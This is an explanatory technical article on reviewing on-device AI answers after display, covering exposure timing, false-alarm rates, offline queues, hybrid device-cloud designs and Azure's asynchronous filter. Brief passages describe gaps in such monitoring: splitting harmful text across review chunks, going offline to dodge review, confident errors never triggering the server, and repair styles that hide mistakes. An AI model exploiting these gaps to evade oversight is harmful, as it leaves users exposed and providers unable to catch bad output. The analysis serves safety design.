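# Asynchronous server-side review of responses already generated by on-device models

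## How reviewing an answer after it is shown works

Asynchronous server-side review is a way of supervising a language model that runs on a user's phone, laptop or watch. The model answers at once, and the device sends a copy of the conversation to a server, where a larger model or a specialised classifier checks the answer. If the check finds the answer dangerous or wrong, the provider can remove it from the screen, put a warning beside it, or record it. By then the user may have read some or all of it.

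A model small enough for a phone works without a connection, replies quickly and uses none of its provider's server time. It is also weaker than the models in data centres, and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites studies in which the compression that makes a model fit on a device introduced or worsened safety flaws. A server can run a much better checker, but waiting for it before showing each answer would lose the speed advantage. Checking afterwards is an attempt to keep the speed and still use the better checker. How well this works depends mostly on how long the check takes, how quickly people use what they read and how rare harmful answers are. We can work out a lot from these quantities with simple arithmetic, even before looking at any real system.

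### One exchange from start to finish

The *local model* is the language or image model that runs on the user's device and produces the response. The *reviewer* is the model or classifier on the server. It may be a general-purpose model instructed to act as a judge, or a *guard model*, which is trained only to sort requests and responses into safe and unsafe. The device sends the server the *exchange*, which consists of the user's request, the local model's response, and any context, such as earlier messages or a document the user was asking about. The *verdict* is the reviewer's decision about an exchange, for instance pass, warn, retract or flag.

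Suppose someone asks a phone assistant whether bleach and vinegar make a good bathroom cleaner, and the local model answers yes, although the mixture gives off chlorine gas. First, the model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and the app displays each word as it arrives. The *exposure window* opens with the first usable word and closes when the review's verdict takes effect on the device.

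Next the app uploads the exchange, with an identifier that links the eventual verdict to the right message. It can upload the request before the model starts answering, which lets the reviewer start early on exchanges it can judge from the question alone. In the bleach example, the reviewer has to wait for the answer, because only the answer is bad.

Choosing how much context to upload is hard because a reviewer judges better when it sees more of the conversation, but the user then has to share more of it. Zhou and colleagues built SAFESHIELD, a safety system for small, locally deployed models that answer from retrieved documents. Its last stage decides whether an answer may be released. When they withheld the retrieved evidence from that stage but left the checking mechanisms in place, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Checking an answer against documents is a narrower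 job than spotting harm in general, but spotting harm also requires context. For example, a reviewer can't judge the answer "yes, that mixture is fine" without knowing which mixture it refers to.

The server adds the exchange to a queue. Moderation companies already sell this as a service. With Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal asynchronous content moderation*, a customer submits text or images as a background task and gets the result later, either by querying for it or through a callback, a message sent to a web address the customer supplied. Phones seldom have a public web address, so in practice the callback would go to the app developer's server, which would then push the verdict to the phone. This extra step would make the exposure window a little longer.

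Once the server reaches a verdict, the device has to act on it. This can be complicated because the user may have scrolled away, closed the app, or asked more questions that build on the bad answer. In that last case, the app must delete the answer from the stored conversation history as well as the screen. A chat model takes the earlier conversation as part of its input, so later answers will otherwise keep relying on the bad one. The exposure window closes only when the device has carried out the verdict, however fast the review was.

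### Holding the answer back or letting it go

*Asynchronous review* lets the user see a response without waiting for the verdict, while *blocking review* hides the response, or the next part of it, until the reviewer has finished. SAFESHIELD uses blocking review. For each request, it decides whether to admit it, which policy applies, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. The release decision comes after generation and before delivery. Zhou and colleagues observe that a system without an explicit release decision in effect releases everything. Asynchronous review does this too, but then adds a decision about whether to recall the response, which their scheme does not include. They also remark that moving a decision to a different point changes what it can control, which seems right here. A check before delivery can keep the user from seeing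 the bleach advice, but the same check ten seconds later can only influence what the user does next.

Schemes that pair a small model with a large one to improve answers can also block. In *Minions* (2025), a cloud model reads the small model's response and either produces the final answer or requests more information from the small model, so the final answer has to wait for that review. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few words and a large model verifies them. If the small model is on the device and the large one is on a server, no word can appear until a network round trip has finished. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with its own design, which immediately shows the user the first four to eight words, "irrevocably committed", and has a cloud model continue from there.

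How much text the reviewer checks at a time is independent of whether the review blocks. Developers who stream a model's output to the screen typically assemble the fragments and submit the full text for checking, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*. The text can also be checked while it is still growing, and Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to divide it. The application can send a batch every time N characters have accumulated, or it can use a sliding window, sending the latest N characters each time X new ones have appeared, so that consecutive checks overlap.

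The overlap is needed because the meaning of one batch can depend on text in another. If one batch ends with "you should never" and the next begins with "mix bleach and vinegar", a reviewer that sees only the second will object to a correct warning. A harmful sentence can also pass review if it is split into two halves that each look harmless. With overlap, the reviewer checks each character roughly N/X times, or four times for a 200-character window that advances by 50. Alibaba Cloud offers a faster service that it says keeps the check under 100 milliseconds per segment, and recommends it for the simple batches.

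That documentation concerns models that run on servers, so it covers the checking but not the on-device generation. It also shows that blocking and asynchronous review can overlap. The procedure begins by intercepting each segment before display, but its instructions for a detected threat include revoking text already on the user's screen.

### Retracting, warning and flagging

A *retraction* removes or replaces a response that the user has already been able to see. Alibaba Cloud's procedure allows either, with a preset compliant reply as the replacement. Retraction is the strongest available action and the most annoying when the reviewer is wrong, because the user watches a good answer disappear. It affects only the copy that the app controls, so it can't remove screenshots, pasted text or what the user remembers.

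A warning leaves the original text in place, so it does less damage than removal when the reviewer is wrong. When the reviewer is right, a warning can include information that would be missing if the text were simply removed. Someone about to mix two chemicals learns more from "this mixture gives off a poisonous gas" than from a message that the answer is no longer available. Cheng and colleagues built three styles of repair into their system: a sentence that begins with "Correction:", a natural-sounding change of direction, and a joke that treats the error as a deliberate detour. They consider the explicit correction most appropriate when the stakes are high. Whether late corrections change what people believe is an empirical question.

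A *flag* is a record that an exchange broke a rule. It goes to the provider, a guardian or a human reviewer, and doesn't change what is on the screen. Delay matters much less for a flag than for the other two actions. If the local model gives the bleach advice to many people, a report that arrives an hour later still lets the developer find and fix the fault, though it doesn't help the person in the bathroom.

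Flags are useful only if someone can reconstruct what happened. SAFESHIELD keeps what Zhou and colleagues call a Decision Trace, which records the stage that made each decision, the policy and evidence behind it, and the outcome. The trace includes passes as well as interventions, on the reasoning that letting something through is also a decision. A system that reviews answers after display would also need to record when the text appeared and when the verdict took effect. Otherwise, the provider cannot tell how long anyone was exposed to the text.

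### How much the user reads before the verdict

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the reading speed. Cheng and colleagues cite research estimating that adults read silently at about four words a second.

Suppose the local model writes a 150-word answer at 15 words a second, finishing in 10 seconds. The user starts reading when the first word appears and needs 37.5 seconds to read the whole answer. Each verdict takes effect 1.5 seconds after the text it covers is complete, including the time for the upload, the queue, the check and the return trip.

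If the reviewer waits for the whole answer, its verdict comes at 11.5 seconds, when the user has read 46 words. If it reviews the answer in blocks of 30 words instead, the first block is complete after 2 seconds and the verdict on it comes at 3.5 seconds, when the user has read 14 words. The verdict on the third block (words 61 to 90) comes at 7.5 seconds. The user has then read 30 words and would not reach a harmful passage in that block for another 7.5 seconds.

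| Arrangement | First text appears | If the first block is bad | If the third block is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, whole answer | at once | verdict at 11.5 s, 46 words read | verdict at 11.5 s, 46 words read |
| Asynchronous, 30-word blocks | at once | verdict at 3.5 s, 14 words read | verdict at 7.5 s, 30 words read |
| Blocking, whole answer | 11.5 s | user sees none of the answer | user sees none of the answer |
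| Blocking, 30-word blocks | 3.5 s | user sees none of the answer | user sees the first two blocks only |

In general, with blocks of *n* words, a writing speed of *g*, a reading speed of *r* and a delay of *d*, the verdict on block *k* arrives at *kn*/*g* + *d*, and a steady reader reaches that block at (*k* − 1)*n*/*r*. In the example, the verdict on the second block arrives at 5.5 seconds, before the reader reaches the block at 7.5 seconds, and the gap widens with each later block. So a steady reader can start only the first block before its verdict arrives.

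Shrinking the blocks has limited benefit because the delay stays the same. With blocks of 10 words, the first verdict arrives earlier, at about 2.2 seconds, when the user has read about 9 words. Smaller blocks also give the reviewer less context. The problem is worst for very short answers, such as "yes, that mixture is fine", because at these speeds a user finishes any answer of eight words or fewer before a verdict can arrive.

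The fairest comparison for asynchronous review is the last row of the table. After the initial wait of 3.5 seconds, a new block clears every 2 seconds, while the user needs 7.5 seconds to read one, so the user never waits again. Asynchronous review in blocks saves only about 3.5 seconds per answer, and it exposes the user to the first 14 words before they are reviewed. This is a much weaker advantage than a comparison with the 11.5-second wait would suggest. The case for showing the answer before it is reviewed improves when the network is slow and becomes strong when there is no network.

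All of this assumes that people read from the top at an even pace, but they often skim. A skimmer looks for the number, the list or the last line, so the risk depends on how much text is on the screen. In the example, that is about 112 words after 7.5 seconds, including the whole of the bad third block, whose first words have been there for roughly 3.5 seconds. A skimmer may already have seen that block, even though a steady reader would not have reached it yet. Copying is worse, because one tap moves the text into an email or a notes app, where it can't be retracted.

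An assistant that reads its answers aloud at an assumed two and a half words a second has spoken only about nine words when the first verdict arrives, so it can still drop the rest. But it cannot take back the words it has spoken, and a listener who has walked away will not see a correction on the screen. The problem is worst for automatic actions. A program that uses the local model's output to send a message or change a setting acts as soon as it has the text, so the second and a half that hardly matters to a person is long enough for the program to act before the verdict arrives.

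### How often the reviewer is right to object

The base rate, meaning the share of exchanges that are harmful, determines how often the reviewer catches harmful exchanges and how often it objects to harmless ones. In another invented example, 100 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and the reviewer flags 90% of those and 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones. It catches 90 harmful exchanges, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms.

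The reviewer therefore objects 1,089 times and is right about 8% of the time. If every objection leads to a retraction, the system withdraws eleven good answers for each bad one, and it may withdraw the bad one too late to protect the user. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, about 99% of the same reviewer's objections would be correct. The percentage is much lower in actual use because harmful answers are rare, and a better score on the laboratory test would not reveal this problem.

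A provider could lower the rate of wrongful objections to 0.1%, which would cut false alarms to about 100, roughly one for each catch, though a stricter threshold usually means more misses. It could also match the action to the reviewer's confidence, with retractions for near-certain cases and warnings or silent flags for the others. Uploading only a random tenth of the exchanges would reduce uploads, false alarms and expected catches by 90%. That might be acceptable for finding faults in the local model, but it would give the person asking almost no protection.

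The 100,000 uploads also matter in themselves. There are about 1,100 for every catch, and nearly all of them concern people who did nothing wrong and got a decent answer. Many of those people probably preferred a local model because they expected their words to stay on the device. They already can't rely on that. 赛迪研究院's *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a Chinese research institute's study of the security risks of on-device models, warns that phone assistants labelled "on-device" often send instructions and screenshots to the cloud, and that users cannot tell whether the companies then train models on them. Reviewing every exchange would make uploads constant instead of occasional.

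Delaying the review does not cause the 10 misses, 999 false alarms or 100,000 uploads, since blocking review with the same reviewer would produce the same numbers. Compared with blocking review done in blocks, showing answers before they are reviewed saves 3.5 seconds each, or about 97 hours of waiting over the 100,000 exchanges. However, up to 90 harmful answers that users would never have seen in full stay on the screen until the verdict takes effect, and 999 good answers disappear while people are reading them.

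Compared with no review, reviewing an answer after it is shown delays nothing and shortens up to 90 harmful exposures, but it also causes the wrongful retractions and requires the uploads. The full comparison weighs the time saved on every answer against the harm within the exposure window, the wrongful retractions and the data uploaded. The result depends largely on how quickly the harm happens. Bad advice about a diet takes weeks to hurt anyone, so a warning that arrives ten seconds late is almost as useful as an immediate one. A warning that arrives after the user has pasted a password into a fraudulent form is too late to keep the password from being stolen.

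### When the reviewer is out of reach

Local models are most useful offline, where no server can check their answers. Android Authority's *Google's underrated AI app unlocked 3 amazing on-device AI tools* describes how its writer tried a chatbot on his phone without internet during a flight to Thailand, asking for phrases he should know and for opinions on the in-flight films. The app has no server-side review, but if it did, the verdicts would have had to wait until he was back online. For an answer given at the start of a ten-hour flight, the exposure window would be about 36,000 seconds, compared with 11.5 seconds in the earlier example.

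The device would have to keep a queue of unreviewed exchanges and upload them when a connection returns. There seems to be little published work on how such a queue should behave, so the recommendations here are inferred from the design. The queue records everything the user asked while offline, and people choose on-device models for privacy, so it needs encryption and a date after which the device deletes it. The device should probably upload a question about medication before one about films, even if the question about films came first.

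The verdict also needs different handling. Silently removing a paragraph from a conversation that ended hours ago achieves very little. A notification that identifies the error is more likely to help, provided the user still has a decision to make. The delay matters less for a flag, with one exception. Asynchronous review depends on the device reconnecting, so a person who wants to misuse the local model can avoid review by switching the phone to flight mode, taking the answer and deleting the app before going back online.

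The designer first has to decide whether to show unreviewed answers. Engineers would call showing them "failing open" and withholding them "failing closed". If the assistant fails closed, it has to hold its answers whenever the network drops, so it loses the main advantage of a local model. If it fails open, people act on answers that haven't been checked.

The choice is harder in an emergency. Tom's Guide's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* describes Survival LLM, a program for personal computers that answers questions about first aid, food safety and repairs offline. In the developer's own tests on 22 emergency and first-aid questions, the largest models got 21 right, and the model recommended for computers with 16 to 31 gigabytes of memory got 14. The tests used an earlier version of the program's reference library.

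Fourteen good answers out of 22 is a poor score for first aid, but withholding every answer would also take away the good ones from someone who may have nothing else to consult. Survival LLM partly substitutes for a reviewer by displaying the passages it drew on, so that the user can do some checking on the spot. This works only if the user has time and is calm enough to read them.

A sensible default is probably to show most answers offline with a plain label saying that no one has checked them, and to withhold answers in a short list of categories where a wrong or malicious answer does serious and immediate harm. The label has little downside, but people will disagree about the list, because mistakes in medical answers can be severe and yet the person asking may need an answer. The local model or a small classifier on the device would also have to recognise those categories, so some of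 the judgement would still depend on a weaker model than the server's.

### Whether any product works this way

An October 2026 search of English and Chinese web pages, research papers and news found no shipped text assistant that works exactly like this, with a local model answering first and a server reviewing the answer afterwards. The search was not exhaustive, and a company could run such a review without advertising it. The search did find several similar systems, but most of them divide the work between device and server in some other way.

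Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, describes a typical design with four settings: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, device only, and cloud only. The two "prefer" settings fall back on the other location when the first is unavailable. All four determine where the answer comes from, and none has the cloud model review an answer the device has already given. Safety checks for Google's own on-device model run on the phone. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, the Android service that hosts the model handles the safety of inputs and outputs and keeps no record of either after processing. This protects privacy but leaves the service with nothing to send to a reviewer later.

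In July 2026 China's internet regulator cleared seven smartphone AI services, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung Galaxy AI, the first time it had approved models made specifically for phones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The search found no sign that any of the seven reviews answers after displaying them, although providers in China need regulatory approval and have good reason to police what their models produce.

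MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) described a planned filter from Alibaba that would run on the device itself, analysing and modifying the output of Apple's models to meet government requirements. By August 2026, Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support, but the release was still to come, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. The mainstream design for on-device assistants, according to 赛迪研究院, gives simple, frequent tasks to the local model and sends complex ones to the cloud, where the server again answers in place of the device.

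Research surveys sort the field along similar lines. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways small and large models cooperate on an answer into three categories: assigning the task to one model, splitting it between them, and combining both approaches. None of these categories covers reviewing an answer that the user already has. The survey does describe small models as giving first responses and writing drafts, with a cloud model available for harder reasoning, which is already part of the arrangement needed for such a review.

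## Research designs in which the device answers and the server corrects

In some published designs, a server improves on an answer the device has already given. The closest to asynchronous review is an unsigned invention note, *Dual Edge-Server Language Model Orchestration Framework for Low-Latency Response Generation* (2024), published on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website for publishing inventions without patenting them. A small model on the device, trained to imitate a larger one (distillation), answers at once. The device then sends the question and answer to a large model on a server, which is tuned to correct the assumptions in such answers. The device keeps the server's improved answer as context for the small model's later replies.

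Suppose the small model tells a user that bleach and vinegar make a good cleaner. A few seconds later, the device stores a corrected answer in the conversation's context. If the user then asks how much of each to use, the small model should reply that nobody should mix them, but a user who asks nothing more never sees the correction. The abstract includes no step in which the device tells the user the first answer was wrong, and the full title ends with "Passively Improved Stored Context", which suggests the inventors mainly wanted better answers later in the conversation.

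That is a reasonable aim for a chat about holiday plans, where a weak first answer does little damage and the user will probably ask something else. It works badly when the first answer gives dangerous advice. Users who get a clear, confident answer have little reason to ask again, so those most convinced by the mistake are the least likely to see the correction. Those who do ask again get a reply that contradicts the earlier one, perhaps without an explanation, and must work out which to believe.

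The server's answer will differ from the local one almost every time, if only in wording or detail, so showing the user every correction as it arrives would be overwhelming. Someone has to decide which differences matter. The design produces a better answer but doesn't judge whether the original was acceptable, which a safety review must do.

### Showing both answers

*Hybrid answers on a head-wearable display using an edge large language model* (2025), a Google patent application, describes a design for devices such as smart glasses in which the user does see the server's answer. A small model in the glasses writes a short answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has also learned to add a "delegation token" when a request needs a fuller answer. The glasses display the short answer and, if the model has added that token, contact the server in the meantime. When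 the server's answer arrives, the glasses show the two together.

The glasses can send the server the request, the tokens, or the tokens' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them. A server that receives embeddings doesn't have to compute them again, so it can start sooner. Requests above a set length or complexity skip the small model and go directly to the server.

Google expects the small model's answers to be shorter or less accurate than the server's, and treats the server's answer as an addition to the first. None of the application's 20 claims, which define what the patent would protect, includes removing or correcting the first answer. If the two disagree, the wearer sees conflicting answers and may not know which came from the better model. Labeling each answer with its source would help, but not if the wearer has already acted on the first one.

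For safety, the bigger weakness is that the small model determines when the server helps. *Selectively Triggering Server LLM Based on Local LLM Response Entropy* (Shin, 2024) proposed a more explicit trigger with a similar weakness. As the device's model chooses each token, the device calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures how evenly they are spread across the possible tokens. If the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If the threshold were 1 bit, only the second case would bring in the server. The device would then join the server's answer smoothly to the local one.

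Entropy can detect some kinds of ignorance, but it is a poor measure of danger. The first line of a poem can have high entropy because there are many good ways to begin. A model that has wrongly learned that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix may say so with near certainty, and the device would then never consult the server, so a safety reviewer has to see confident answers too.

### Committing only the first few words

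Cheng and colleagues limit the damage from the device's mistakes by having it write only the first four to eight words of a response. The cloud model receives the question and this opener, with an instruction to write only the continuation, so that the two parts read as one response. The system is designed for watches and glasses, which lack the power to continuously run even a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their on-device models have 8.8 to 29.5 million.

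The main benefit is the time to the first token:

| Stage | Cloud model alone | Small model on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 50 to over 500 ms | none |
| Waiting in the server's queue | 100 to over 4,000 ms | none |
| Processing the request | 50 to 500 ms | 42 ms |
| Producing the first token | no separate figure | 3 ms |
| Total time to first token | 0.2 to over 5 s | 45 ms |

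The device had written four words after 55 ms. Cheng and colleagues measured the device's times on an Orange Pi, a small single-board computer standing in for a watch, but took the cloud's times from ranges in earlier research, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumed server. At the slow end of those ranges, four of the five seconds are spent in the queue, and a provider could shorten the queue by buying more capacity. At the fast end, the device saves about 0.15 seconds, which hardly seems worth a second model.

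The opener hides the cloud model's delay only for as long as it takes to read. At four words a second, eight words keep a reader busy for two seconds. If the cloud model takes five seconds, the reader spends the other three looking at an unfinished sentence. A longer opener would cover more of the wait, but it would also give the small model more chances to make a mistake. When Cheng and colleagues used a large cloud model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, it had to correct the opener instead of continuing it 3.7% of the time for four-word openers, 8.4% for eight words and 16.4% for sixteen.

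The tests used 403 prompts, about half from public question sets and half from real users of a chatbot. If the rates cover all 403, they correspond to 15, 34 and 66 corrections. The rate rises by roughly one percentage point with each extra word. If a model this small kept making errors at that rate, about four in five 150-word answers would need a correction. The models that run on phones are much larger and should do far better, but the server may still have more to correct when the device commits more text before the server responds.

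Eight-word openers do well because many of them stop before stating anything that could be false. In one of the paper's examples, the small model was asked how many people live in Seattle. It wrote "As of 2021, the estimated population of Seattle", and the cloud model supplied the figure of about 749,000. When the small model had 16 words, it gave the figure itself, incorrectly, as "approximately 37 million people".

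Some openers take a position, though. In another example, someone asked whether reality television has any benefit to society. The small model, with fewer than 30 million parameters, began "Yes, reality TV shows have a significant benefit", and the much larger cloud model went on to explain the benefit. The cloud model might have said yes anyway, but the small model's opener set the position. This wouldn't count as an error, since nobody would call the opener false or incoherent. For medical or legal questions, a premature "yes" could be the most consequential word in the answer.

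The quality ratings don't show whether this happens often. Another language model rated the joined texts for fluency, coherence, repetition and consistency of style, and was told to ignore factual correctness. The best combination averaged 4.67 out of 5, while Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, averaged 4.59 on its own. The much larger cloud model therefore added very little on these measures, though they would not reflect any gain in accuracy.

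Cheng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare joined answers with answers written entirely by the cloud model. The published percentages correspond to 42 votes for the joined answer, 34 for the cloud model's and 74 ties. The volunteers seldom minded the change of author, which is good evidence that the handoff works as interface design but little evidence about whether the answers were right.

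### Smooth and explicit repairs

When the opener goes wrong, the cloud model has to repair it in the same response. Cheng and colleagues wrote separate instructions for explicit, natural and humorous repairs. The explicit repair gives the label "Correction:" and then states the right information in one sentence. The natural repair starts with a bridging sentence of at most 12 words and must not explain the mistake or use blunt words such as "wrong" and "incorrect".

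One of the paper's examples is a question about TFLite Micro, software for running small models on very limited chips. The device's opener was "TFLite Micro is a company that specializes in". The explicit version included the correction that TFLite Micro "is not a company", followed by a description of what it is. The natural version began with "Wait, that's not right" and gave the same information conversationally. The humorous version completed the false sentence with a made-up claim about spacecraft sensors, then added "just kidding".

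The 15 volunteers ranked the three repairs for ten questions each, giving 150 rankings. Cheng and colleagues found that natural recovery came first most often and that explicit correction came last in more than half of the rankings:

| Style of repair | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery | 44.0% | 34.7% | 21.3% |
| Humour | 36.7% | 40.7% | 22.7% |
| Explicit correction | 19.3% | 24.7% | 56.0% |

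People's preference for natural recovery would be bad for safety if this kind of repair hid the error, but the examples suggest that it doesn't have to. Cheng and colleagues describe natural recovery in one place as not flagging the error and in another as acknowledging it naturally, and in all three of the full examples in their appendix, the cloud model openly admits the slip. The volunteers may have disliked the stiff label "Correction:" more than hearing about a mistake. If so, a repair could be friendly and still be clear about the error.

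It would be risky to rely on that, though. The instruction for natural recovery is to move on without explaining, so a cloud model that followed it more closely would conceal more. The sample was also small, and the 150 rankings are not independent because they came from only fifteen unpaid volunteers, all from one institution and its surroundings. The example questions covered topics such as the age of Seattle's Space Needle, where it hardly matters if a reader misses the repair. The volunteers reported which version they liked, which doesn't show which one they would notice or remember. Experiments on belief after correction measure that more directly.

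Cheng and colleagues still keep explicit correction as the default, and they prefer it when stakes are high because it puts factual accountability ahead of smoothness. This seems right for dangerous advice. Someone who has read that two chemicals are safe together needs to know that the claim was false, and a smooth change of subject might leave them believing it. Choosing the style by popularity would also be a mistake, since people rank repairs while reading a transcript but would need them while handling the chemicals.

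The label alone doesn't guarantee a clear correction, because the instruction for the explicit style also forbids repeating or quoting the opener. When asked how old the Space Needle was, the small model began "The size of a space needle is determined". The cloud model's explicit repair was "Correction: The age of the Space Needle is determined by its construction date", which leaves the reader to work out what was wrong. For safety, the instruction should probably require the correction to identify the false claim and, where it matters, include what to do now.

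Humour is the worst choice here. The cloud model is instructed to finish an incomplete opener quickly before turning back, which can make the bad sentence longer, as it did with the spacecraft sensors. A joke also makes a malfunction look intentional, and users who believe it was will trust the device's next answer more than they should.

### Leaving less to repair

Mistakes are harder to correct in speech because there is no on-screen text to edit. *Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that repeated revisions, especially in spoken dialogue, harm users' trust, confidence and engagement. The paper's system, ConvFill, avoids most revisions by having the small model keep the conversation going with remarks that fit the question but don't answer it, while a large model works out the answer. The large model sends short pieces of information, which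 the small model puts into its own words. Cheng and colleagues had rejected scripted fillers such as "let me think about it" as repetitive and robotic. ConvFill partly addresses that objection by fitting its fillers to the conversation.

Srinivas and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on 290,571 synthetic examples to produce fillers with no substance, then tested whether the fillers contradicted the information that came later. On two sets of factual questions, an automatic classifier found no contradiction in 87% to 98% of fillers, depending on the small model and the question set. In a user study, 18 participants ranked ConvFill about level with large models used directly and found it significantly more responsive.

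This approach is attractive for safety because the user hears something at once, but the device withholds the facts until the server responds, as it would under blocking review. However, the small model has to stay vague, so the device can no longer give a useful answer by itself. Two seconds of vagueness is acceptable for a question about mixing chemicals, but without a connection the user would get only the vague reply.

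*RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) lets the small model say something substantive but checks it first. When the user stops speaking, a fast speech model drafts about five words. A verifier, a tiny classifier that reuses the speech model's internal calculations, decides whether the draft is good enough to say aloud. If it is, the system speaks those words, which takes about two seconds, while a slower pipeline transcribes the question and has a larger language model write the rest. If not, the user waits for the slower pipeline. The larger model can also correct an approved draft aloud, with phrases such as "wait, I mean".

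With synthetic conversations and GPT-4.1 as the larger model, the first five words were ready within 81 ms in 90% of responses, compared with 1,006 ms for the slower pipeline alone. Both figures leave out network delays and speech synthesis. The 81 ms figure also makes the design look slightly faster than it is, because it leaves out the slowest 10% of responses, including the 8% in which the verifier rejected the draft. With real voices, the average, which includes every rejection, was 269 ms, compared with 748 ms. That is still much faster, but Mai and Liang timed their local models on a data-centre graphics card, and a phone would probably be slower.

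The verifier approved 95% of the good drafts. Depending on the test, people or models had judged between 82.5% and 95% of five-word drafts to be appropriate. At the higher figure, 950 of every 1,000 drafts would be good, and the verifier would approve about 903 of them. Since it approved about 920 of every 1,000 drafts overall, about 17 of the 50 bad ones would also get through. These figures are rounded, so the true number could be quite different, but the verifier clearly misses some bad drafts.

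Mai and Liang trained the verifier to recognise drafts that make sense in context. A harmful draft can also make sense in context, so a safety version would need different training examples. The order of the checks would transfer well to that version. A weak check that takes almost no time first blocks the worst openings, and a stronger model then repairs some of what gets past it.

*KAME* (2025) has no such gate, as Mai and Liang point out. Its speech model works in steps of about 80 ms and starts answering immediately. While the user is still talking, a larger language model receives partial transcripts and typically sends candidate responses every 100 to 500 ms. The speech model uses these to steer what it says next, so a correction can arrive within the same answer, perhaps within the same sentence. The system can't retract words it has already spoken, so this design shortens the user's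 exposure to errors but doesn't prevent it.

### Harmful requests

Most of these experiments test whether a server can improve text that is weak, false or incoherent. Cheng and colleagues also ran a small safety test, with 80 prompts that a model shouldn't answer directly. Their 28-million-parameter model explicitly refused 31 of them. In 33 of the other 49 cases, the cloud model steered the response to something harmless, such as a refusal or a safe alternative. In the remaining 16 cases, a fifth of the total, neither model is recorded as producing a safe outcome.

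Cheng and colleagues present the cloud model as an additional safety layer, and the 33 rescues support this. However, the test lacks the cloud model's results on the same 80 prompts without the opener. If it would have refused nearly all of them, letting the small model start made the combined system less safe than the cloud model alone. That is at least plausible, because a model that must continue a set of instructions has less freedom than one that writes the whole response. When asked how to crack software, the small model sometimes began in this instructional style.

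A neutral opener causes fewer problems. When a user wanted to pirate music, the small model began with "The best way to get individual tracks in", and the cloud model finished the sentence with "nice quality is to purchase them legally". An eight-word opener is also too short for most dangerous instructions, but it is long enough for false reassurance, such as "Yes, you can safely mix bleach and vinegar".

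The correction rates are an even weaker guide to safety. They count the openers that the cloud model corrected, and Cheng and colleagues report no independent count of the openers that were wrong. A cloud model that missed half of the errors would produce a lower rate, which would look better. Its general instructions also make oversights more likely, because they forbid it to mention, evaluate or negate the opener and allow corrections only as an exception. The model has to make the text flow and also judge whether the opener should be there, and these jobs conflict. For safety, it would be better to give the judgement to a separate reviewer that isn't responsible for the flow.

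That reviewer could sometimes act before the whole opener was visible. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the device could display the opener at reading speed instead of all at once. At four words a second, an eight-word opener would take about two seconds to appear. If a verdict came back after half a second, the device could drop most of the opener before the user saw it. Their design treats those words as final, but the display method doesn't require this, and the change would not slow the user down.

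It is hard to have a server correct answers without giving up some privacy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design eventually sends every query to the cloud model, including sensitive ones. For uses such as health and personal advice, they recommend sending as little data as possible and obtaining proper consent. The designs by Google and Shin can keep some exchanges on the device, because they contact the server only when the small model signals a need. But these exchanges include the small model's confident mistakes, which the server then can't correct.

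## Cloud filters that report after the text has been sent

Microsoft and Amazon both let developers show users text before a safety filter has finished checking it. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, offers this as the Asynchronous Filter. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, offers an asynchronous mode for its filters, called Guardrails. In both services, the model and the filter run in the cloud, so the provider already has the text and can stop the rest of an answer from leaving its servers. A server-side reviewer of a phone assistant's answers would have neither advantage. The two services are still useful evidence because their documentation describes in detail what can reach the user before the filter finishes.

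### What Azure sends and when

By default, Azure uses blocking review. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure buffers part of the answer, filters it and sends it only if it passes, so the text arrives in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends each token as soon as the model produces it and runs the filters at the same time.

Azure delays only its check on the answer. It still checks the request before answering, and returns an error if the request breaks the rules. The main filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and an optional one looks for known texts such as song lyrics. A dangerous reply to an innocent question about bleach and vinegar fits none of these categories, so Azure would probably pass both the question and the answer, even with more time to check them. A provider worried about that kind of mistake would need a different reviewer.

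The app receives the answer as a stream of messages. The first contains the result of the check on the request. Most of the others contain one token each and no filter results. Annotations arrive among these messages, and they contain no new text but give the filters' results for a stretch of text that Azure has already sent. start_offset and end_offset mark where that stretch begins and ends, and check_offset marks how far the filters have fully checked. All three count characters from the beginning of the prompt, so the answer doesn't start at zero.

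Microsoft publishes two sample streams, one for the question "What is color?" and one for a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude":

| Annotation | check_offset | start_offset | end_offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is color?", during the answer | 44 | 44 | 198 | safe in all four harm categories |
| "What is color?", after the last token | 506 | 44 | 571 | safe in all four harm categories |
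| "Hey Jude", first | 65 | 65 | 1,056 | safe in all four harm categories |
| "Hey Jude", second | 65 | 65 | 1,056 | known text detected, answer stopped |

In the first row, the filters have a favourable result for 154 characters, but check_offset is still at the start of the answer, so they haven't fully finished checking any of it. The second row arrives after the message that marks the end of the answer, so an app that stopped listening when the model stopped writing would miss it. An app that labelled text "unchecked" until check_offset reached the end would never remove the label in this sample, because the stream closes with check_offset 65 characters short of end_offset.

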